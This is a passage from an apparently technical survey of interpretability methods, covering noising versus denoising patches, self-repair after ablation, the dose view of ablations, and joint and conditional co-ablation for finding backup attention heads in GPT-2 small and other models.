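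Head 9.6 is a more extreme case. Noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473, so an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that a head which copies the right name harms the task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues group it with the heads whose loss other heads compensate for, but even full compensation would only reduce the measured effect to zero, so it doesn't explain the increase. The Negative Name Mover Heads may also suppress "Mary" less when a Name Mover Head stops promoting it. This would fit Vaidvanathan and colleagues' finding that the effect of head 10.7 depends on the Name Mover Heads.

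The heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite pattern, with almost no pure effect and a large positive interaction. Restoring their signal in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie has almost no effect because the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the Name Mover Heads to copy. Their contribution has an AND structure because it requires both the signal and a prompt containing those names. The S-Inhibition Heads behave similarly, although three of the four have modest pure effects of 0.13 to 0.25.

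The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct name in both experiments. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe these heads' positive interactions as a sign that other heads partly oppose the harm. This fits head 10.7, whose harm shrinks from 1.614 to 1.249 when the rest of the network is clean, but it hardly applies to head 11.10, whose interaction is only 0.021.

The pure effect also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts was larger than the size of its average. The averages are precise because there were 1,000 prompt pairs, but many of them are poor predictors of the effect on any single prompt.

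### Which heads each ranking misses

Suppose an experimenter ranks all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful and keeps the top 26, the size of the published circuit.

| Ranking | Circuit heads in the top 26 | Circuit heads it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 19 | Name Mover 9.6, both Negative Name Movers, and four Backup Name Movers |
| Denoising | 14 | S-Inhibition 8.6, all three Duplicate Token Heads, three of the four Induction Heads, both Previous Token Heads, both Negative Name Movers, and one Backup Name Mover |

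Head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising, while head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising. Each method therefore almost misses a head that the other ranks first or second. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Mover Heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

The two lists together contain 23 of the 26 heads. The three missing heads lower the logit difference in both experiments, so they are at the bottom of both rankings. Sorting by absolute effect size would recover them. But the combined list would also contain up to 19 heads from outside the published circuit. The comparison also assumes that the published circuit is correct. That circuit is a reasonable standard because Wang and colleagues found it by tracing paths and ablating groups of heads, not by ranking single patches, but it leaves out the MLP layers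 and failed their strictest completeness test.

### Removing the interaction or reporting it

An experimenter who sees the interaction as a confound can use denoising alone, which excludes it by definition. But this misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Those heads are essential to the behaviour, so a ranking without them describes the circuit poorly.

Choosing counterfactual inputs close to the clean one also shrinks the interaction, but it has a similar drawback. When the counterfactual only swaps the names in the indirect-object prompts, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree. However, noising then leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. This is probably because the swap does not change the position of the repeated name. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore not evidence that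 an experiment has found every relevant component.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the interaction. They argue that its sign and size provide information about a component's role that neither effect provides alone, and that a large value is a sign that the component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. They also argue that controlling for every interaction would require testing combinations of components, which is infeasible in large models, while measuring a single component's interaction takes only the four runs.

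Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the idea partly from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe that statisticians often treat the interaction term as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry useful clinical information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection in younger people and lower it in older ones. A single average effect would have hidden this difference.

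The recommendation is sound, and the extra runs take little compute, but the interaction is less useful for identifying roles than the table of ten heads may suggest. Vaidvanathan and colleagues already knew each head's role from earlier work, so they showed that the values fit the known groups but did not show that the values could have revealed them. The fit is also imperfect, since three of the eight Backup Name Mover Heads lack the negative interaction that the others have. A positive value is ambiguous because Induction Heads that help the task and Negative Name Mover Heads that harm it both have one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the values would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions separate less neatly into groups of heads.

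## How other components compensate after an ablation

Noising head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, although restoring the same head in a counterfactual run raises it by 2.58. Part of the gap arises because other heads change their output once 9.9 stops promoting "Mary". Researchers call it self-repair when other components offset an ablation. The output then changes less than the lost contribution would suggest, so an important component can look irrelevant even with a well-chosen input pair, outcome measure and controls.

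### Measuring the gap

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the change in the correct next token's logit when they ablate the head and let everything after it recompute. The direct effect is the amount the head's output adds to that logit on the direct path to the unembedding, with the scale of the final layer norm held fixed.

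self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text brings its direct effect close to zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing downstream changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up for 60% of the loss.

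The result can also be negative. If the logit falls by 0.9, the formula gives −0.4, because later components relied on the head and now perform worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not study it. Repair and breakage can happen in the same run, so the result can be near zero even when the ablation changed how later components behave. The measure works best for heads near the end of the network, because an early head may have almost no direct effect even if many later components depend on it.

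### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while tracing the indirect-object circuit. When they ablated the Name Mover Heads, the Backup Name Mover Heads took over. This complicates the search for a circuit because the heads an experimenter finds depend on which heads have already been ablated. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, since it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

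McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers while running the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

1. Compute the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's preferred answer, at the last token.
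2. Replace the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 other prompts, because the effect of a single replacement is noisy.
3. Compute the direct effects of all later layers again and compare them with the intact run.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would, even though an ablation can also break later layers that use the layer's output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 left most later attention layers unchanged, but layer 20 contributed substantially more than before. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less after an ablation.

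In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of the response there came from the MLP layers. The name therefore only partly fits the evidence, because the compensation at that layer consisted mainly of reduced opposition, not of other heads taking over.

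McGrath and colleagues found that compensation can arise without dropout. They consider the dropout explanation disproved, but their result does not rule out that dropout contributed to compensation in GPT-2. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about two names are narrow tests, and replacing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models, using a million tokens for most models. They replaced each head's output with its output on other text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In several model families, other components partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads.

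The amount of repair varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Repair was almost absent on some tokens and exceeded the head's contribution on others, where removing the head raised the logit of the correct token. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M has a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. An average over many prompts can therefore misstate what happens on any one of them.

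Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final layer norm remains. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the scale by which the layer norm divides it falls from S to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio of the scale before ablation to the scale after, S/S′, is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, without any component computing anything new. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

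Across models, the layer norm restored about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. Freezing the layer norm's scale removes this part of self-repair but leaves the rest.

Some of the remaining self-repair comes from neurons that erase what earlier components wrote. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one that reads it adds −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards.

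A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and these changes largely cancelled out.

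Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism. They also described a hypothesis, iterative inference, that would make self-repair unsurprising. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an experimenter removes a Name Mover Head, the stream still carries the signal that a name is needed, and a later head that can copy names responds to it. In support, they found that the Backup Name Mover Heads copied names when given the input that the Name Mover Heads normally receive. However, heads with more basic jobs, such as induction heads, did not seem to be repaired, which counts against the hypothesis.

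### The dose axis

In the October 2026 preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has one explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and an ablation only reveals this response.

They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on judging whether factual statements are true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed attribute. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. The outcome measure is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

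In each model, much of the verdict depends on one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement removes 53% to 57% of the model's total margin.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, any replacement value v corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

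The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its normal activation and −1 when it takes the partner's activation. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron carries no information about the verdict. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, with an average of 1.5 over the dataset.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
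|---|---|---|
| Its own activation | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| The dataset mean, 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation does not remove the signal here. On the true statement it pushes the neuron past its value for the false one, and on the false statement it doubles the normal signal. The dose also depends on the pair. If the activation were 2.1 on the true statement and 1.9 on the false one, zero ablation on the true statement would give a dose of −20. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses of up to 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement the value comes from.

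Ablating the core therefore applies a different, unmeasured dose to each prompt. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse those experiments. Ordinary text has no partner prompt, so it is unclear how to assign it a dose.

### Measuring a component inside the altered model

To see how a later component reacts, Ahmad and colleagues apply one intervention inside another.

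1. Set the core to dose λ on a statement and record the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement, measured from that statement's own normal value, and save the later component's activation.
3. Return to the first statement with the core still at dose λ, and overwrite the later component with the saved activation.
4. Subtract the new margin from the first one.

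The difference, E(λ), is the later component's contribution in the altered model. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Both runs on the first statement alter the core by the same dose, so the damage from altering it cancels in the difference. Everything after the later component recomputes, so E includes that component's indirect effects, which Rushing and Nanda's measure leaves out.

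Ahmad and colleagues find that between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution is close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + gain × λ

The term "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The gain is how much the component's contribution changes for each unit of the core's signal. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, because it opposes whichever verdict the core favours. If the core favours "true", the component favours "false", and if an experimenter reverses the core, the same gain makes the component favour "true". A component with a positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

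They chose the components to test from the model's weights alone, looking for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 components that come after the core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion of counterweights may reflect how they chose the components, and it varied by model. All 18 in Llama were counterweights, compared with 11 of 19 in Mistral.

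The count of 68 is weaker evidence for a linear response than the preprint's summary suggests. A component passed if its gain was not zero, even if a line fit its response poorly, so a component that switches on at some threshold could also pass. In a simpler version of the fit, the line explained 11% or less of the variation for a few components that passed, although the median for the MLP neurons that passed was 76%.

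Testing the fitted lines at new doses gives better evidence. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at +½ and −½. The lines were typically off by about 9% of a component's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, and a curve through the three fitted points had about one sixth of the line's total squared error. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly linear in this range, which is evidence against a sharp threshold but not against a gradual one.

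The line does not fit outside the range. For neuron 13033 in layer 27, a strong counterweight in Qwen, the fitted line has an own term of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. The table compares this line with the measured contributions, averaged over true and false statements.

| Dose | Line | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −2.95 | −2.87 |
| −1 (fully reversed) | −0.63 | −0.51 |
| −3 | +1.70 | +3.08 |
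| −5 | +4.02 | +4.20 |
| −7 | +6.34 | +4.37 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the responses outside the range as levelling off. This neuron's response eventually does, but between −1 and −3 its contribution rises about 1.5 times as fast as before. No natural input produces doses this large, so the steeper rise may be an artefact, or a fixed gain may not describe the response.

Ahmad and colleagues ran two further checks on what produces the gain. For the three components they examined most closely, the layer norm accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its partner's need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that this check does not carry over to deletions. In the second check, the size of the gain correlated with how closely the core's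 output direction matched the component's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the gain comes from the trained network and not from the intervention, but the match predicted the component's effect in the intact model about equally well and did not predict the sign of the gain.

### Backups that switch on, or opposition that is released

Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged either because another component was cancelling it or because another component replaces it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate both cases with a toy network whose output is y = x + f, where x equals the input u in the intact network. In the first case, f = −x, so f always cancels x and the output is 0. In the second, f is 0 as long as x = u and becomes u as soon as x differs, so f replaces x. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases.

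Intermediate values of x distinguish the cancelling network from the replacing one. With u = 1, reducing x to 0.5 changes f from −1 to −0.5 in the cancelling network and from 0 to 1 in the replacing one. An ordinary ablation tests only one value of x and misses the range where the two differ, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength of the ablation.

The toy networks also differ in the intact run, where f is −1 in one and 0 in the other, but this difference is less informative in a real model. Suppose a component's own term is +0.1 and its gain is −0.1. It contributes 0 in the intact model, +0.1 when the core is neutral and +0.2 when the core is reversed. Ablating the core would make this inactive component active even though its gain never changed, so a component's inactivity in the intact model is not evidence that it switches on.

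The existing evidence favours released opposition for some components. The erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied and the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In a small experiment, Rushing and Nanda also added different multiples of a head's output to its own input. In GPT-2 medium, the direct effect of head 21.1 fell in proportion to the amount added, as expected if the head had a fixed negative gain.

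The Backup Name Mover Heads are a harder case because they are the standard example of components that switch on. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads from their list are in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven of these had a reliable gain and a roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights.

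Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover Head, had by far the largest gain, at −0.89. Callum McDougall and colleagues had earlier shown that this head suppresses names the model is already predicting. The five backup heads among the seven had gains between −0.02 and −0.13, which add up to about −0.31. If the heads' contributions simply add, bringing the core to the neutral dose produces nearly three times as much compensation through head 10.7 as through the five backups together. In this experiment, most of the compensation after the loss of the Name Mover Heads was a reduction in suppression.

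Of the remaining three heads, two backups had gains too small to distinguish from zero. The third, the other Negative Name Mover Head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7. This fits the dose account, since 11.10 receives much of the core's signal through 10.7, but it also means that a single core does not always produce a line. The results also depended on including the intact run. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without it, two of the ten heads no longer had a reliable gain, while head 8.10 had one even though it comes before the core and cannot respond to it.

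Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with almost no gain in the intact model could still become active after an ablation, and their experiments don't rule this out. They studied one answer position on the true-or-false task and mostly chose components whose outputs are readable as words about truth. They make a good case for a fixed gain in the components they measured, at doses between −1 and +1. Their claim that a fixed gain explains self-repair in general is still a conjecture, and the change in scale at the layer norm also contributes to self-repair under ordinary ablation.

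A released counterweight also doesn't replace the missing component. On average, a neutral ablation brings the core to a dose of about 0, where the neuron in Qwen still contributes about −1.79 according to its line. The neuron still opposes the right verdict, but less than before, which raises the margin. Finding heads that do take over a missing component's function requires removing several components in the same run.

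### Silenced and damaged brains

Neuroscientists ran into a version of this problem in the zebra finch experiments described earlier. Hu and colleagues compare those experiments to self-repair because in both cases the measured effect combines what the targeted part does with how the rest of the system reacts.

Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Suddenly silencing a song region in birds exaggerated the region's importance, which resembles what happens when an ablation breaks downstream components. Self-repair instead makes a component look less important than it was. The recovery of birds with permanent damage is a closer parallel to self-repair, but the birds took time to recover, whereas a language model compensates within a single run and with fixed weights. The nearest equivalent of a lesion in a network would be to remove a component and continue training.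 If the network recovered, that would show only that it can learn to manage without the component.

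## Intervening on several components at once

A joint intervention changes two or more components in the same run. When two components can each do the same job, ablating one leaves the other to do it, so only ablating both shows that either matters. For example, Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads only after ablating the Name Mover Heads.

### Two causes that each suffice

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses two cases from the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. An experimenter who removes one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed.

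A network can overdetermine an output when a component's response levels off. Suppose two neurons, A₁ and A₂, drive a component B according to

B = 1 − e^(−3(A₁ + A₂))

With both neurons at 1, B is 0.998. Setting either one to 0 lowers B only to 0.950, but setting both to 0 lowers B to 0. Ablating both therefore has about 21 times the effect of ablating one, and a search that tests neurons one at a time would probably discard both.

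Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption and argues that single ablations find the active cause but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup does not fully compensate. If it fully replaced head 9.9, ablating 9.9 alone would not change the output, so the experiment would miss 9.9 too. Under preemption, experimenters can still start by ablating known components, which can reveal new ones, but under overdetermination they have no hint about which components to ablate together.

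Using more varied prompts can sometimes replace a joint intervention. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make country names more likely. The neurons look redundant on a narrow set of questions, but more varied prompts would activate one without the other. Mueller also recommends switching components on as well as ablating them, since a sufficient cause will produce the behaviour by itself.

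It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs in practice. In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of parallel causes in networks usually add up, so each cause has a visible effect of its own.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues accounted for redundancy in their criteria for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in a set C work normally and every other head's output is fixed at its mean. Let M be the set of all heads in the model.

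- A circuit C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is complete if, for every subset K of C, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model leave similar logit differences.
- It is minimal if, for every head v in C, there is some subset K such that removing v has a large effect once K is gone.

A network that works like the bottle shows why all three are needed. It outputs 1 if A₁ or A₂ is working and 0 otherwise, and it also contains a component, A₃, that doesn't affect the output.

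| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Yes | No. Without A₁, the circuit outputs 0 and the model 1 | Yes |
| A₁ and A₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes. Once A₁ is gone, removing A₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0 |
| A₁, A₂ and A₃ | Yes | Yes | No. Removing A₃ never changes the output |

A test of faithfulness alone would accept a circuit that leaves out one of the two causes. A rule that keeps only the components whose removal matters by itself would reject both. Minimality avoids this by letting the experimenter choose K, the set of other components to remove first, but that also makes the test lenient. A head can pass because it matters once K is removed, even if no natural prompt causes that damage, so passing does not show that the intact model uses the head.

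A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for the subsets on which their circuit would do worst in the completeness test, and the circuit failed.

### Splitting a joint effect into interactions

Let N(A) be the fall in the logit difference when an experimenter noises component A in a clean run, and N(A, B) the fall when the experimenter noises A and B together. Then

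N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + x(A, B)

where the cross-interaction x(A, B) is whatever the two single effects fail to account for. It also equals the change in A's effect once B is ablated. With three components there are three pairwise cross-interactions and one three-way term for what is still missing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising any set equals the sum of the single effects plus one such term for every subset of two or more components. Each single effect also contains the component's own interaction with its bypass.

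Each term is defined as a remainder, so the formula is exact for any network but cannot predict a joint effect that nobody has measured. A set of 26 heads has 67,108,837 cross-interactions.

| How A and B are connected | N(A) | N(B) | N(A, B) | x(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B needs A's output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Their contributions add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

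Cross-interactions have the opposite signs to the single-component interaction term, which is positive for an AND gate and negative for an OR gate. The single-component term compares noising with denoising, while a cross-interaction compares two ablations.

In the indirect-object circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction between each of the four S-Inhibition Heads and each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected if the S-Inhibition Heads depend on the signal from those earlier heads.

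The Negative Name Mover Heads also depend on the S-Inhibition Heads, but all eight cross-interactions between the two groups are positive. Noising head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 after the loss of S-Inhibition Head 8.6. The head's effect moved towards zero, as it does for any dependent component, but the change is positive because the effect was initially negative. The sign of a cross-interaction is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter knows whether each component helps or harms.

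Redundancy also occurs between MLP layers. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the model's preference for later years by 0.374 logits, and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, a positive interaction. Layer 2 also interacts positively with layer 3, so it partly duplicates the effects of both layers. Earlier work had described the first few MLP layers mostly as a chain, which would make every interaction between them negative.

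When a group of components is small, every subset can be tested, as Yavuz did for all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in the two-step riddles. A scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the subsets' effects, depending on the model, but the subsets typically had only about 80% of the effect that the unscaled sum predicted. Few pairs had a noticeable interaction (between 4 of 726 and 11 of 660). The shortfall could come from many interactions too small to detect, since rounding in the model's arithmetic alone changed results by 0.125 to 0.5 logits.

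### Why ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

On 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with their values from a sentence about three unrelated people. Noising the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. They note that Shi and colleagues observed something similar in 2024 when removing connections instead of whole heads.

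The result makes sense because noising every head is the same as switching to the other sentence. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so if every head at every position takes its value from the counterfactual run, the final "to" receives the same information as in that run and the model gives the same output. The counterfactual sentence mentions neither Mary nor John, so the model should favour neither name on average. The fall of 3.68 is therefore roughly the model's whole preference for the right name, and a fall of 4.75 leaves it preferring "John" by about one logit.

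The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. When the circuit is intact, they help the model, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is already noised, they push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Counted as drops, these effects are 1.44 and −1.08, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. The joint effect is then 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52, which equals 3.68 up to rounding. The drop of 4.75 from noising the circuit alone is therefore partly a property of a hybrid network that combines the outputs of 26 heads on one sentence with those of 118 heads on another.

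The circuit also looks less faithful here than in Wang and colleagues' test. Noising everything outside it lowers the logit difference by 1.44, from about 3.68. In their test, which used mean activations and treated token positions separately, the drop was 0.46, from 3.56.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a search for the backups of a known set of components. The experimenter supplies this set, for example the three Name Mover Heads, and the method ranks all other heads by how much their importance grows when the set is removed.

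1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate one candidate head and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the known set and save the logits as a new baseline.
4. Ablate the known set and the candidate together, and measure how much the logits change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and an ablation lowers the logit for "Mary" by 1. The weighted variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16. Lowering both logits by 1 would give 0, since the probabilities would not change. The measure does not require a correct answer, so researchers can run the search without specifying what the backups do. For GPT-2 small, with 141 candidates,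 the search takes 283 ablated runs per prompt.

The subtraction removes the importance a head already had. The remainder reflects every interaction between the candidate and the known set, including higher-order ones. With three Name Mover Heads, each candidate has seven such interactions (three pairs, three triples and one set of four). The higher-order ones seem to matter little here, because a version that used only the pairs did almost as well (an AUC of 0.927 instead of 0.941). That version needed twice as many runs.

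### Why the intact model can hide a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that some common scores cannot detect a fully dormant backup. Let q be 1 when the known components work and 0 when they are gone, let b be the backup's activation, which is 1, and let w be the change in the logits that favours the right answer. The logits are

z = base + (q + (1 − q)b) w

In the intact model, q = 1, so the factor multiplying w is 1 for any value of b. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 also has zero gradient and no effect when ablated alone, so any score computed from only these three values is the same for both components. When q = 0, the factor becomes b, and ablating the backup removes w entirely.

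The proof covers only those three readings of each component, taken separately. In GPT-2 small, some scores based on other measurements of the intact model do identify the backup heads. Each AUC measures how well a score ranks the eight documented Backup Name Mover Heads above the other candidates.

| What the ranking uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
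| Effect of ablating each head after the Name Mover Heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between those two ablation effects (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| How closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the Name Mover Heads, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the indirect object's name, intact model | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference after the Name Mover Heads are gone | 0.971 |

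Conditioning clearly helps, and most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. But an experimenter who knew that backups for a Name Mover Head should attend to names could find them without ablation, so conditional co-ablation is most useful when the experimenter doesn't know what to look for.

The ranking is also less precise than an AUC of 0.941 might suggest. Only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, and four of them appear in the top eight and about six in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and placed all eight in the top 20, though division can become unstable when a head's original effect is near zero.

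The labels could also favor conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the Name Mover Heads, which is half of that method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore also defines backups from the intact model alone, as heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little to the answer. This gave five heads, three of them on the original list. On the new labels, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444, so the result does not depend on how the labels were made.

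### Matched wrong sets

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, and the backup heads might respond to any such disturbance rather than to the loss of the Name Mover Heads in particular. To test this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the search with other sets of three heads. From 5,000 random sets, it selects the 16 that best match the Name Mover Heads in how much their removal hurts task performance, how much it changes the whole output, and how deep they are in the network. On new prompts, searches using these sets recovered the backups with an average AUC of about 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the Name Mover Heads. Adding four unrelated heads to the Name Mover Heads lowered the AUC to 0.74.

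This control is stronger than a random set, but it matches the damage that remains after compensation. Removing the three Name Mover Heads lowers the logit difference on these prompts by only 0.28, from 2.57, although together they contribute 2.52 directly. A wrong set can match the 0.28 because its heads hardly matter. The S-Inhibition and Induction Heads are better evidence, since removing either group does much more damage (about 1.3). They scored 0.69 and 0.36, so heavy damage alone does not reveal the backups either.

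In the same experiments, removing the Name Mover Heads raises the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. So the documented backups supply only about half of the compensation through heads. The rest is consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that much of the compensation comes from heads that stop suppressing the right name.

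Joint ablation confirms that the backup heads matter. Removing the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30, removing the three Name Mover Heads lowers it by 0.28, and removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The effects of removing each head individually add up to only 0.67. About half of the original logit difference remains after all eleven are removed, so other components must still be contributing to the answer.

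### Backup heads that gain nothing

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured each backup head before and after removing the three Name Mover Heads. Their results fit poorly with the usual view that backup heads switch on. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when each head is noised. The last column is the sum of the original effect and the cross-interaction with the Name Mover Heads.

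| Head | Behaves like a Name Mover Head | Effect with the Name Mover Heads intact | Effect after their removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads gain almost nothing. Head 11.2 gains the most. It hurts performance on the task in the intact model but helps after the removal.

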